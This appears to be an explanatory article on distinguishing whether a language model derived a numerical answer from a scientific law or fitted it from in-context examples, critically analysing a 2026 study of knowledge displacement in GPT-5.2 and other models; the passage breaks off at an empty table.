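# Applying a formula or fitting the examples: how to tell which a language model did

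## Two ways to reach the same number

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. When asked for a number, it can often use more than one method to find it. It may recall a relevant law, such as the one describing how a hot object cools, and use it to calculate the answer. If the question includes solved examples, the model may instead look for a trend in them and use that to get the answer. Both methods can give the same number, so checking it against an answer key does not show which method the model used.

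People who evaluate language models run into this problem with many kinds of questions, not just numerical ones. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call it the "right answer for the wrong reason". Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that a headline accuracy figure does not show whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it. Numerical problems are useful for studying this because we can calculate in advance what answer each route would give.

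### Some terms

A prompt is the text a user gives the model. In-context examples are solved cases included in the prompt. The model reads them before it answers, but they don't change the model itself. A "zero-shot" prompt has no examples, and a "10-shot" prompt has ten. End-to-end accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct, regardless of how the model reached them.

Researchers have two main ways to study how a model reached its answer. One is to read its reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it writes before the answer. The trace is useful evidence but not a record of the computation, because, as Xiao and Zhu point out, a model can reach an answer internally before it writes a tidy argument for it, or write a faulty argument and still answer correctly. The other is to examine the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes the text. Researchers train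 a linear probe, a simple model that is in essence a weighted sum, to estimate some quantity from those activations. They score the probe by R², where 1 means the estimates are perfect.

### A drug leaving the blood

Suppose a patient receives a dose of a drug, and the amount left in the blood after *t* hours follows the law

y = 100·exp(−0.1t).

The patient loses about 9.5% of the remaining drug every hour. A prompt explains what the numbers are, gives five examples and then asks for the amount at another time. The examples are 90.48 at t = 1, 81.87 at t = 2, 74.08 at t = 3, 67.03 at t = 4 and 60.65 at t = 5.

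Formula derivation means recalling a law of the domain, working out its parameters from the given data and computing the answer. Here the model would recall that the body clears many drugs at a rate proportional to the amount left, which gives a curve of the form y = y₀·exp(−kt). It would then use two readings to find the rate constant k, which is ln(90.48/81.87), or 0.1, and the starting amount y₀, which is 90.48·exp(0.1), or 100. At t = 3.5, the formula gives 70.47.

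Example fitting means estimating the answer from the pattern in the input-output pairs, without using the domain's law. The simplest fit is the least-squares line, the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared errors on the five examples. It is y = 97.17 − 7.45t. Calculating it requires only the numbers, not the knowledge that they describe a drug. At t = 3.5 the line gives 71.10, which is 0.9% too high, so a marker who allows a 1% error accepts both this answer and the formula's.

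This distinction comes from *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which calls the two strategies knowledge-driven derivation and example-driven fitting. The paper illustrates them with a problem in which a model is given a few temperature readings from a cooling object and must find when the object will reach a stated temperature. A model using Newton's law of cooling works out the temperature of the surroundings and the cooling rate from the readings, then solves for the time. A model that fits examples skips the law and estimates the time from the times in the solved cases.

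Models also mix the strategies. Jang and colleagues count a trace as a hybrid when the model uses a formula but takes its coefficients from the examples. In their tasks this departs from derivation, since each problem comes with its own readings and the examples have different parameters. In the drug problem, all the readings belong to one patient, so using them to find k is part of the derivation. A mixture there might instead involve drawing the straight line, getting −51.8 for t = 20, and then answering zero because nobody can have a negative amount of drug in their blood.

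A model can also recall a stored answer, without using a law or a trend. If this exercise appeared in the training text with its solution, the model could reproduce 70.47 from memory. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles so that the trick disappeared. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the solution is that Friday is the horse. In the altered version the cowboy leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to solve. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the more often they got it right and the more often they got its altered version wrong. The models answered without extended reasoning, and allowing it might have narrowed the gap. The same design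 works for numerical problems if the problem is changed slightly so that the remembered answer is no longer correct.

### Where the strategies agree, accuracy is silent

Between t = 1 and t = 5, the straight line stays within about 1.2% of the law. If answers within 2% count as correct, a model that always used the line and a model that always used the law would both score 100% on questions from that range. Asking a thousand more questions from the same range would give a more precise estimate of accuracy, but it would not show which method the model used.

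Psychologists who study how people learn functions have the same difficulty. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) describes an experiment by McDaniel and colleagues in which people learned to predict one number from another. The hidden relation was V-shaped, and the training cases all lay near the bottom of the V. Afterwards everybody could predict new cases inside the training range, but only some could continue the arms of the V beyond it. The others gave flat predictions that stayed within the values they had already seen. Training scores had not revealed this difference, because people can score perfectly in training either by abstracting a rule or by memorising cases.

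### Inputs that separate the strategies

A diagnostic input is a test case on which the candidate strategies predict clearly different answers. For the drug problem, inputs away from the examples are diagnostic. The table compares the law with the straight line, the least-squares parabola (y = 99.77 − 9.68t + 0.371t²) and the crudest strategy, copying the answer of the nearest example.

| Time in hours | Law | Straight line | Parabola | Nearest example |
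|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 70.47 | 71.10 | 70.45 | 74.08 or 67.03 |
| 10 | 36.8 | 22.7 | 40.1 | 60.65 |
| 20 | 13.5 | −51.8 | 54.8 | 60.65 |

At t = 10, an answer of 36.8 rules out the line. An answer of 22.7 is more informative, because it is hard to see how a model would reach that number without using the line. An answer of 31 would be wrong but wouldn't show which method the model used, since it may have recalled the law and made an arithmetic mistake. So it helps to work out the wrong answers beforehand and check which one the model gives, instead of only counting failures.

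Which input is diagnostic depends on the rival model. The parabola is only 9% off at t = 10, so a lenient marker could accept it, but it turns upward after about 13 hours, when the drug level should keep falling, and is far off at t = 20. Statisticians have formal criteria for choosing inputs. One is T-optimality, which *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on flexible nominal sets* traces to Atkinson and Fedorov. *Hybrid algorithms for generating optimal designs for discriminating multiple nonlinear models* explains that it is based on the squared difference between two models' mean predictions. For the law and the line, the squared difference is 0.4 at t = 3.5, about 199 at t = 10 and over 4,200 at t = 20. However, the best design depends on which model is true and on its parameters, and the experimenter usually knows neither.

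The point with the largest gap is not always the best test of a language model. At t = 20, the line gives an impossible amount, which might lead a model that had been fitting a line to switch to another method. At t = 10, the line gives 22.7, which is plausible, so the model has no such reason to switch.

Choosing inputs this way can greatly reduce the number of steps needed. A simulation in *Toward a New Application of Real-Time Electrophysiology* compared two accounts of how people forget a list of words, one in which recall falls exponentially with time and one in which it falls as a power of time. At each step, a program chose the delay at which the two predictions differed most, given the results so far. With 30 simulated participants, it took about three steps on average to reach 95% confidence in the correct account. It took seven with a conventional fixed set of delays, and ten were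 not enough with random delays. Without such planning, researchers can go years without noticing that their experiments cannot tell two models apart. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2024) mentions models in cognitive science that turned out to be indistinguishable under certain conditions, which researchers recognised only after running many experiments.

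### A fit with the right kind of curve

A correct answer at t = 10 means the model did not fit a line or a parabola to the examples or copy a neighbouring value, but it does not show that the model recalled anything about drugs.

Each example is about 0.905 times the one before it. A model that detects this ratio can keep multiplying by it. Five more steps from 60.65 give 36.8 at t = 10, and another ten give 13.5 at t = 20. This model has fitted an exponential curve to the examples, and it extrapolates exactly as well as one that applies the law because both use the same curve. Even the arithmetic can be the same. The difference is whether the model got the exponential from the subject of the question or from the pattern in the numbers, and testing other values of *t* cannot reveal which. The people who continued the V in McDaniel's experiment had likewise found a rule in the examples, with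 no textbook law of the V to recall.

The distinction matters because language models are rather good at fitting curves. In *From Words to Numbers* (2024), models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 performed linear and non-linear regression from examples in the prompt about as well as standard statistical methods. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models on randomly generated functions, so there was no scientific law or stored answer to recall. Each model received up to 49 noisy input-output pairs and had to predict the output at a new input. The errors were generally close to those of Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that had the advantage of being set up for the kind of function being tested, and well below those of copying the nearest example. This is strong evidence that language models really can fit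 examples. However, the new inputs came from the same range as the examples, so the experiment mostly tested how well the models fill gaps between them.

The evidence on going beyond the examples is more mixed. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023) reports that language models can continue linear and exponential trends from bare sequences of numbers, and links this to their ability to add and multiply. ("Zero-shot" here means that nobody trained the model on the series; the earlier values are still in the prompt.) Other pattern-fitters do worse. Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, which are specialised forecasting models rather than language models, struggled with exponential growth in tests reported in *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026). *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes transformers, the type of network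 behind most language models, that were trained only on straight lines with inputs between 0 and 1. Their predictions broke down abruptly when the test inputs moved into a region absent from training, even though the function was still a straight line.

A model that fits the examples may or may not pass a test far from them, so a pass doesn't show whether the model fitted the examples or applied the law. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to vary something other than *t*. One option is blinding, which means removing or disguising names, units or values so that the model cannot use stored knowledge. Another is to remove the examples and state the starting amount and the rate instead. With nothing to fit, a correct answer must come from derivation or from a stored answer, which shows that the model *can* use the law. It may not do so when the examples are back in the prompt. Jang and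 colleagues found that adding examples reduced the use of the law even when the law had generated them, an effect they call knowledge displacement.

### Why it matters which one a model used

Which strategy a model uses matters because people ask models about cases they have not already solved. When those cases don't resemble the examples, the two strategies can give different answers.

Suppose a doctor wants to know when the amount of drug will fall to 10 units. The law gives 23 hours. The straight line gives 11.7 hours, about half as long, and nothing about that number looks odd. A doctor who had tested the model at a few points between one and five hours would have found it reliable.

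Suppose the next patient has a kidney disease that halves the rate at which the drug leaves the blood. At t = 3.5 the law, with k = 0.05, now gives 83.9. The straight line fitted to the old patient's readings still gives 71.1, and the fitted exponential, which matched the law for that patient, still gives 70.5. The old readings alone don't show how kidney disease would change either curve. In the law, k is the rate of clearance, so a model using the law can halve k. Changing the conditions can therefore distinguish recall of the law from a well-chosen fit, even though changing *t* cannot.

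Errors in the examples can affect both methods. If someone types 70.65 instead of 60.65 for the fifth reading, the least-squares line moves up and gives 74.1 at t = 3.5, an error of 5%. A model that uses the exponential law could flag the reading as suspect, since the amount cannot rise between the fourth and fifth hour without a new dose. But using the law does not prevent errors from ordinary measurement noise. If the first reading is one unit too high and the second one unit too low, a derivation from only those two readings gives 30.2 at t = 10, when the true value is 36.8. Fitting the same law to the logarithms of all five readings gives 36.5.

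## Sixty science problems, with and without examples

In April 2026 Jang and colleagues reported giving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sixty science problems, one of them very like the drug problem above. The model attempted each problem without examples and with ten. Its overall accuracy barely changed, from 73.2% without examples to 71.8% with them. But in all five subjects it derived its answers from formulas less often when it had examples, which is the evidence for knowledge displacement. The drop is clear, but it is harder to establish that the examples suppressed anything, and that depends on what the model did instead.

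### The problems

Each problem has observables, hidden parameters and a target. The observables are the three to eight measurements in the prompt. The hidden parameters are one to four quantities that the prompt does not state but a solver can work out from the observables using the law. The target is the number the question asks for. In the drug task, the observables are readings from a patient, the hidden parameters are the starting concentration and the rate constant, and the target is the concentration after 24 hours.

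Biology, chemistry, economics, geoscience and physics have twelve tasks each. The tasks use textbook laws, such as the Nernst equation for the voltage of an electrochemical cell and Snell's law for the bending of light, because these were probably in a language model's training data. A solver can find the hidden parameters from a system of linear equations in only three of the sixty tasks. The others need fractions, logarithms, quadratics and so on, so a straight line fitted to the examples will usually be wrong.

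A prompt with examples lists ten more cases of the same task. In the drug task, these are ten other patients, each with readings and a concentration at 24 hours, which the researchers calculated from the same law. The prompt does not show the hidden parameters or any working. Unlike the five readings in the earlier drug problem, these examples do not lie on a single curve, so fitting them means finding a pattern that links a patient's whole set of readings to the answer. A model that knows the law can ignore all ten examples.

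GPT-5.2 attempted 50 versions of each task, with different numbers in each, both with and without examples, for a total of 6,000 trials. The instructions in every trial were to show the reasoning step by step and finish with a number. Smaller runs, with 30 trials per task, tested three other models and varied the number of examples.

### Sorting the reasoning traces

The 6,000 traces were too many to read by hand, so Jang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, sort them into formula derivation, example fitting and hybrids. A trace counted as a derivation only if it referred to a named equation and worked out the parameters algebraically.

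To check the labels, two people sorted the same 100 traces, half of them from prompts with examples. They agreed on 98, and GPT-4o agreed with their joint verdict on 96. That agreement is good, but less impressive than it looks because most traces are formula derivations. If the sample resembled the full set, only about 14 of its traces were of the other two kinds, and a classifier that called every trace a derivation would have matched about 86. Both disagreements between the two people were about whether a trace was a derivation or a hybrid, and most of the effect of adding examples is a shift between those two labels.

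The labels also describe only what the model wrote, not necessarily what it computed, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Accuracy and strategy

The table shows accuracy and the share of traces labelled as formula derivation. All figures are percentages, except the changes, which are in percentage points and calculated from the unrounded counts.

| Subject | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, ten examples | Change | Derivation, no examples | Derivation, ten examples | Change |
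|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3 | 72.7 | −15.7 | 100.0 | 80.3 | −19.7 |
| Chemistry | 66.0 | 59.8 | −6.2 | 91.8 | 81.3 | −10.5 |
| Physics | 85.0 | 85.2 | +0.2 | 99.8 | 93.8 | −6.0 |
| Biology | 71.2 | 72.5 | +1.3 | 87.8 | 74.7 | −13.2 |
| Geoscience | 55.3 | 68.7 | +13.3 | 85.7 | 65.7 | −20.0 |
| All | 73.2 | 71.8 | −1.4 | 93.0 | 79.2 | −13.9 |

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its strategy. Adding examples reduced formula derivation by about 20 points in both economics and geoscience, but accuracy fell by 15.7 points in economics and rose by 13.3 in geoscience. In biology, derivation fell by 13 points and accuracy hardly changed, so the accuracy scores alone would suggest that the examples had made no difference.

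Most of the traces that stopped being derivations became hybrids, in which the model still wrote down a formula but calibrated it on the examples. Over all 3,000 problems, derivations fell by 416, hybrids rose by 302 (nearly three-quarters of the shift) and pure example fitting rose by 114.

A few tasks produce much of the change in accuracy. In geoscience, accuracy rose from 26% to 100% on the task about the time a grain takes to settle, and from 58% to 98% on the one about the offset along a geological fault. These two tasks account for about 70% of the subject's gain, and without them the gain is 4.6 points. In economics, accuracy on a task about the income a consumer needs fell from 76% to 14%. Without that task and the next worst, the subject's drop shrinks from 15.7 points to 9.2. When Jang and colleagues treated each task as a separate small study, the economics drop and the geoscience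 gain remained statistically significant, but the chemistry drop did not, because accuracy rose on some chemistry tasks and fell on others. It fell from 100% to 44% on the Nernst task, for example, and rose from 12% to 78% on a task about the voltage needed to drive a reaction.

### A market and a grain of sediment

Jang and colleagues chose two cases to illustrate the shift, one where it hurt and one where it helped.

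The first concerns a Cournot market, in which a few firms each decide how much to produce and the price depends on the total. The task asks for the consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. Suppose there are two firms, each unit costs *c* to make, and the price is *a* − *bQ* when the firms produce *Q* units between them. Each firm does best by producing (*a* − *c*)/(3*b*) units. For illustration, if *a* is 100, *b* is 1 and *c* is 10, each firm makes 30 units, the price is 40 and the surplus is ½ × (100 − 40) × 60, or 1,800.

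Without examples, GPT-5.2 derived the surplus from the market equilibrium and got all 50 trials right. With ten examples, it got 74% right. In the case Jang and colleagues show, it had switched to a numerical rule of thumb taken from the examples, and the rule varied from trial to trial. Such a rule can fail when the market's parameters change. In the market above, the surplus is 30 times the quantity sold. If *a* rises to 130, the firms sell 80 units and the surplus is 3,200, but multiplying by 30 gives 2,400.

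In the second case, a grain sinks through water at a constant speed, and the task is to find how long it will take after a "depth shift" of about 5.3. The grain originally takes 132.18 units of time to fall about 10.65 units of depth, so its speed is about 0.0806. Without examples, GPT-5.2 correctly divided distance by speed, but it subtracted the shift from the depth instead of adding it, as the benchmark does, and got 66.6. With ten examples, the model wrote that the answers scale with "effective fall distance", multiplied the original time by the ratio of the new depth to the old one, and got the correct answer, 197.73.

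Jang and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they describe the second solution as pattern fitting with no physics in it. At a constant speed, time is proportional to distance, so multiplying by the ratio of depths is the same law in another form. The model needed the examples only to determine the sign. A student who knew the physics but was unsure whether a "depth shift" meant deeper or shallower would also check the solved cases.

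### Accuracy as a sum

Every trace has one label, so overall accuracy is the sum of each strategy's share multiplied by its accuracy:

accuracy = (share of derivations × their accuracy) + (share of hybrids × their accuracy) + (share of fits × their accuracy).

For economics with ten examples, this is 0.803 × 78.2% + 0.177 × 50.9% + 0.020 × 41.7%, which comes to 72.7%.

The sum explains how a similar shift in strategy can have opposite effects on accuracy. Without examples, derivation was right 88.3% of the time in economics, so moving away from it could lower accuracy a lot. In geoscience it was right only 54.1% of the time, mostly because the model used the right law with the wrong numbers, so moving away from it could lower accuracy much less and could also raise it.

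Jang and colleagues attribute the flat accuracy in biology to example fitting doing nearly as well as derivation, at 66.3% against 79.2%. If 13% of trials moved from derivation to example fitting, accuracy would fall by less than 2 points. But most of the biology traces that changed method became hybrids, which seem to have done badly. If both percentages describe the trials with examples, as the counts suggest, only 23 of the 66 hybrids were right. Something else, such as the accuracy of the remaining derivations, must then have improved to keep overall accuracy flat.

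### Where the lost economics answers went

The sum depends on both the shares and the accuracies, but the name "displacement" emphasizes only the shares. The two are easiest to separate in economics because every trace without examples was a derivation. GPT-5.2 got 70 of the 600 economics problems wrong without examples and 164 wrong with them. Those 94 additional errors account for the 15.7-point drop in accuracy.

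| Label | Traces, no examples | Wrong | Traces, ten examples | Wrong | Rise in wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula derivation | 600 | 70 | 482 | 105 | 5.8 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 0 | 106 | 52 | 8.7 |
| Example fitting | 0 | 0 | 12 | 7 | 1.2 |
| All | 600 | 70 | 600 | 164 | 15.7 |

Hybrids account for 8.7 points of the rise in the error rate and example fitting for 1.2. The other 5.8 points come from traces that GPT-4o still labelled as formula derivation. There were 118 fewer derivations than before, yet they contained 35 more errors. If derivation had kept its original accuracy of 88.3%, accuracy in economics would have dropped by 7.5 points instead of 15.7. The change in labelled strategy therefore explains only part of the loss.

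Even the 8.7 points in hybrids may not all be due to the hybrid method, because accuracy within a label also depends on which problems get that label. In one economics task, the model has to find the new ratio of prices after the supply of one good doubles. GPT-5.2 got all 50 versions wrong both with and without examples. The totals by label don't show how GPT-4o labelled the 50 traces produced with examples. If it labelled them all as hybrids, they would make up nearly all of the 52 hybrid errors, and the examples would have caused none of those 50.

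The same argument does not work for the errors in derivations. The model got only 70 economics problems wrong without examples, so at least 35 of the 105 wrong derivations it wrote with examples must be on problems it had solved without them. (This assumes that both conditions used the same 600 problems, as the study's paired statistical test requires.) The model still wrote what looked like a derivation on those problems, but it may have borrowed a convention from the examples without saying so or made more slips with a longer prompt, or GPT-4o may have missed some hybrids.

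A second classification of the traces supports the same conclusion. This time GPT-4o had the expected law for each task and judged separately whether the trace used that law and whether its parameters, constants and arithmetic were correct. In economics, the share of traces with wrong numbers rose by about 14 percentage points, split evenly between traces that used the wrong law and traces that used the right one.

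In geoscience, the second classification gives a fuller picture of the gain:

| Geoscience traces (%) | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right law, right numbers | 43 | 47 |
| Right law, wrong numbers | 44 | 20 |
| Wrong law, right numbers | 10 | 21 |
| Wrong law, wrong numbers | 3 | 12 |

The second row fell the most. Without examples, GPT-5.2 often used the expected law but got the numbers wrong, as it did with the grain. With examples, it made that mistake less than half as often, but the share of traces using the expected law fell from 87% to 67%.

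The label "wrong law" can be misleading here. Jang and colleagues give the grain solution as an example of the third row, although its formula follows from constant speed. For that task, they gave the classifier the equation for settling velocity, which involves the grain's density and diameter and the fluid's density and viscosity. Neither of GPT-5.2's solutions needed that equation. If other tasks have the same problem, some of the fall in "right law" traces is a change in how the model wrote the law down.

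### Did the examples suppress anything?

Without examples in the prompt, a model has nothing to fit. The share of derivations started at 100% in economics and 599 out of 600 in physics, so it had almost no room to rise when examples were added. If a model used the examples in a fifth of cases because they were useful, it would produce the economics result whether or not the examples had interfered with its knowledge.

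The other three subjects provide a slightly better test, because derivation could have risen by between 8 and 14 points, and it fell in all three. It is odd that derivation could have risen at all when the prompt contained no examples, yet GPT-4o labelled 189 of those traces as example fitting. Perhaps the model was extrapolating from the problem's own measurements, or perhaps some labels were wrong. Either way, the label does not always mean that the model fitted examples from the prompt.

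The two kinds of prompt differed in more than the examples. The prompt without examples ended with an instruction to solve the problem step by step. The prompt with examples called them "training examples" and ended with the new measurements followed by "Answer=", a format that suggests filling in the next number. The general instructions asked for reasoning in both cases, so the model still wrote its steps, but the wording could have encouraged fitting. Jang and colleagues accept that the bare format may have contributed to the size of the effect.

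Adding examples also makes a prompt longer. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) compared prompts with and without examples on two text-classification tasks, and the prompts with examples were five to eight times longer. Replacing the examples with random text of the same length still produced between 11% and 79% of the shift in the network's activations, depending on the model. The study measured activations rather than strategies, and classifying news stories differs from solving for a rate constant, but the control would be easy to copy. Jang and colleagues do not report a run with ten examples' worth of irrelevant text. Such a run would show how often the model abandons a derivation just because the prompt is longer.

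Using the examples may also have been reasonable, and Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *Variable names provide priors*. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on formulas in which two inputs play different roles. A beam's depth, for instance, affects how far it bends much more than its width does. In the examples the depth and width were always equal, so a model could tell them apart only by their names. The models mostly followed the names, and their predictions tended to reverse when the researchers swapped the names. As the researchers replaced more of the examples with ones that contradicted the names, the predictions moved towards the examples.

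In four of the five models, this movement was close to what Bayesian updating predicts, where a reasoner starts with a prior belief and revises it according to how well the evidence fits. Ma and colleagues suggest that the suppression in Jang and colleagues' study is the same effect, with prior knowledge contributing less to the answer as examples accumulate.

This explains the result on the sediment grain problem fairly well. The model knew the law but was unsure of a convention, and accuracy rose to 100% once the examples settled it. The same explanation fails for the economics problem, where the examples came from the law the model was already using and should have strengthened its belief in that law. A Bayesian reasoner who could solve the Cournot problem every time would not start getting a quarter of the answers wrong after seeing ten cases that fit the solution.

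Earlier studies showed that models depart from what they know when the examples contradict it, for instance when the labels are reversed. Here the examples agree with the law and models still rely less on derivation, so Jang and colleagues attribute this to the presence of numerical examples alone. They think the model takes whichever route is easiest to compute. They also grant that the geoscience gain comes from conventions in the examples, not from better knowledge. This is close to the sensible-student reading, though they still count those trials as displacement.

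Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, also found that correct examples can hurt performance. They rewrote examples to look different from the question while keeping them correct, for instance by adding irrelevant quantities to worked arithmetic problems. Accuracy fell, especially in smaller models and on harder tasks, and when models classified film reviews it sometimes fell below the score with no examples. They attribute the harm to a mismatch between the examples and the question. That explanation does not carry over directly to the sixty science tasks, because there the examples and the question have the same form.

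Jang and colleagues tried naming the formula, telling the model not to fit patterns, asking it to check its answer from first principles, and having it state the formula before it saw any examples. None of these worked in every subject, which suggests that the model wasn't only misunderstanding what the examples were for. The last did best in economics, where it brought accuracy to 75.4%, still far below the 88.3% without examples. That result is hard to explain if the examples simply make the model forget which law applies, since it had just written the law down. It fits better with the 35 extra errors in derivations, because the model can have the right formula and still use it less well.

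Their other replies come from experiments, described in the next section, that do not depend on GPT-4o's labels. In these experiments they disguised the vocabulary of the problems, supplied worked solutions and measured the probability of particular answers.

### More examples and other models

A separate test suggests that GPT-5.2 usually could not have solved these problems from the examples alone. Jang and colleagues gave it six made-up relations and between zero and twenty examples. When the answer was directly visible in the inputs, five examples were enough for 100% accuracy. When the answer required combining hidden quantities, average accuracy was about 11% with five examples and 14% with ten or twenty. These tasks were different from the sixty problems, but if fitting is generally this weak on hidden quantities, the model must have used formulas for most of the answers it got right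 with examples, and doubling the number of examples would probably not change that.

The three other models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3. The table shows how ten examples changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Economics | Chemistry | Physics | Biology | Geoscience | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −15.7 | −6.2 | +0.2 | +1.3 | +13.3 | −1.4 |
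| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6.9 | −3.9 | +0.9 | +0.6 | +15.3 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −10.3 | +5.3 | −2.5 | +1.9 | +18.3 | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −6.4 | −1.2 | −1.4 | +1.7 | +10.0 | +0.5 |

With examples, all four models did worse in economics and better in geoscience, so the pattern is not specific to GPT-5.2. The clearest case is Claude, which got every economics problem right without examples but only 93.1% right with them, so the examples caused errors on problems it could already solve. On average, though, the three models other than GPT-5.2 did slightly better with examples.

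This replicates the accuracy pattern but does not show whether the other models changed strategy in the same way. The shared geoscience gain may also reflect the tasks more than the models. If a task's wording leaves a sign or convention open, any model will benefit from seeing how the benchmark resolves it.

### More reasoning

Models like GPT-5.2 can reason at length before they begin their answer, and users can choose how much. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the default setting is none, and the model accepts a temperature setting, which controls how random its word choices are, only when reasoning is off. Jang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so their 6,000 trials must have run without this extra reasoning. The model did write out its steps, but only as part of the answer. The Claude trials probably ran the same way, since Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation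 describes the same restriction for slightly earlier Claude models.

A model with more time might try both methods and find that they give different answers. In the Cournot problem, it could derive the surplus, compare the result with its rule of thumb and discard the rule. Jang and colleagues leave open whether much more reasoning would eliminate the effect.

No one appears to have repeated the strategy classification on a newer model or at a higher reasoning setting. The closest evidence, on accuracy in other tasks, is mixed. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, with worked solutions as examples. Accuracy fell for every model on both tests. In mathematics, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. So long reasoning does not by itself prevent examples from lowering a model's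 accuracy.

On the other hand, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that three examples changed GPT-5's accuracy by less than one point when it compared research ideas and predicted which would succeed. This held at low, medium and high reasoning effort. But research forecasting has no formula that examples could lead a model to abandon. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that recent strong models tend to ignore the content of worked examples and use them mainly to format their answers. That does not seem to be true of bare numerical examples, because with them GPT-5.2 stopped deriving its economics answers in about one trial in five.

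## Renamed variables, worked solutions and answer probabilities

Jang and colleagues relied on GPT-4o to label strategies from what GPT-5.2 wrote, so they also ran six experiments that do not use those labels. Four of these change the task or the prompt and measure GPT-5.2's accuracy. The other two use smaller open models, whose answer probabilities and activations researchers can read directly.

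### Replacing the subject's words

If GPT-5.2 relies on a problem's wording to find the right law, it should fail when that wording is removed. Jang and colleagues replaced the scientific vocabulary with pseudonyms and kept the mathematics the same. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Subject | Original, no examples | Original, ten examples | Renamed, no examples | Renamed, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
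| Economics | 88.3 | 72.7 | 2.5 | 40.0 |
| Chemistry | 66.0 | 59.8 | 13.8 | 25.8 |
| Physics | 85.0 | 85.2 | 10.2 | 26.2 |
| Biology | 71.2 | 72.5 | 8.3 | 21.7 |
| Geoscience | 55.3 | 68.7 | 3.5 | 32.2 |

Without examples, average accuracy fell from 73.2% to 7.7%. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model's recall of a law is "recognition, not reasoning", and that this is why examples displace it so easily.

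That conclusion assumes a good reasoner could still have solved the renamed problems, which seems doubtful for many of them. Suppose the model has two readings from the drug problem, 90.48 at t = 1 and 81.87 at t = 2, and must predict the value at t = 24. An exponential curve through both points gives 9.1, a curve of the form 1/(a + bt), which describes some chemical reactions, gives 26.5, and a power law gives 57.2. The word "drug" is a reason to choose the exponential over the other two, which fit the readings equally well. More readings would help, but the prompts contain only three to eight numbers, and each reading takes two of them.

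In economics the words matter even more. In the earlier market example, where the price is 100 − *Q* and each unit costs 10 to make, the same demand and cost figures give a consumer surplus of 1,012.5 under a monopoly, 1,800 with two Cournot firms and 4,050 under perfect competition. The dew-point task in geoscience uses an empirical formula with the constants 6.112, 17.67 and 243.5, which nobody could work out from a few unlabelled measurements.

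How far this objection goes depends on what the renamed prompts still state. A prompt saying that "quantity A shrinks at a rate proportional to itself" would determine the law without mentioning drugs. Evidence from other tests suggests that renaming does little harm when the problem is complete. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, renamed the variables in 1,051 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, sometimes using random strings of letters. The problems still contained everything needed to solve them, and the accuracy of 18 models fell by only a few points. (The small net fall hides some instability. The typical model missed about 40% of the problems it had solved under the original names, so it must have gained others.)

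If replacing names removes information needed to solve a problem, a model has no basis for choosing an answer. In Ma and colleagues' test with a beam's depth and width, the examples fitted either assignment of these roles to the two variables. When neutral descriptions replaced the names, the models rightly favoured neither assignment in their predictions. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a simpler case, in which an anonymisation tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses with numbered placeholders for locations, and the model chose a wrong answer.

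The choice of pseudonyms can also affect the score. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested QwQ-32B on BlocksWorld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, under various sets of substitute names, and accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. Names that fit together in another setting, such as gardening, were among the worst, while random strings led the model to recognise the puzzle and translate the names back. Ma and colleagues also found that names borrowed from an unrelated field gave slightly worse predictions than no names. So some of the collapse in the science problems may come from pseudonyms that suggested the wrong subject.

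An obvious follow-up would add the equation to each renamed prompt. If accuracy recovers, the model lacked only the knowledge of which law applied. If accuracy stays near 8%, the model has trouble using a law in an unfamiliar setting, which would be much better support for Jang and colleagues' conclusion.

Ten examples raised accuracy on the renamed problems by 12 to 38 points, and Jang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can fit numbers without understanding the subject. But examples can also help a solver identify the law. With ten patients' records, it could check whether an exponential or a power law reproduces the ten answers, then use that law to calculate the eleventh. Accuracy does not show whether the model did this or fitted a rule of thumb.

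The two columns with ten examples give a firmer result. Even with examples, renaming the variables lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 33 points (economics) to 59 points (physics). Whatever effect the examples had on its method, most of its correct answers still depended on variable names that showed what the numbers meant.

### Worked solutions

The examples in the main experiment showed no working, so GPT-5.2 might have derived fewer answers because it had no derivations to imitate. To test this, Jang and colleagues gave it ten worked solutions, each with a formula, the parameters and the arithmetic. The solutions either showed the full procedure for the task in the question or came from ten sibling tasks (different tasks in the same subject). The table again shows accuracy in percent.

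| Subject | No examples | Ten bare examples | Ten sibling solutions | Ten same-task solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
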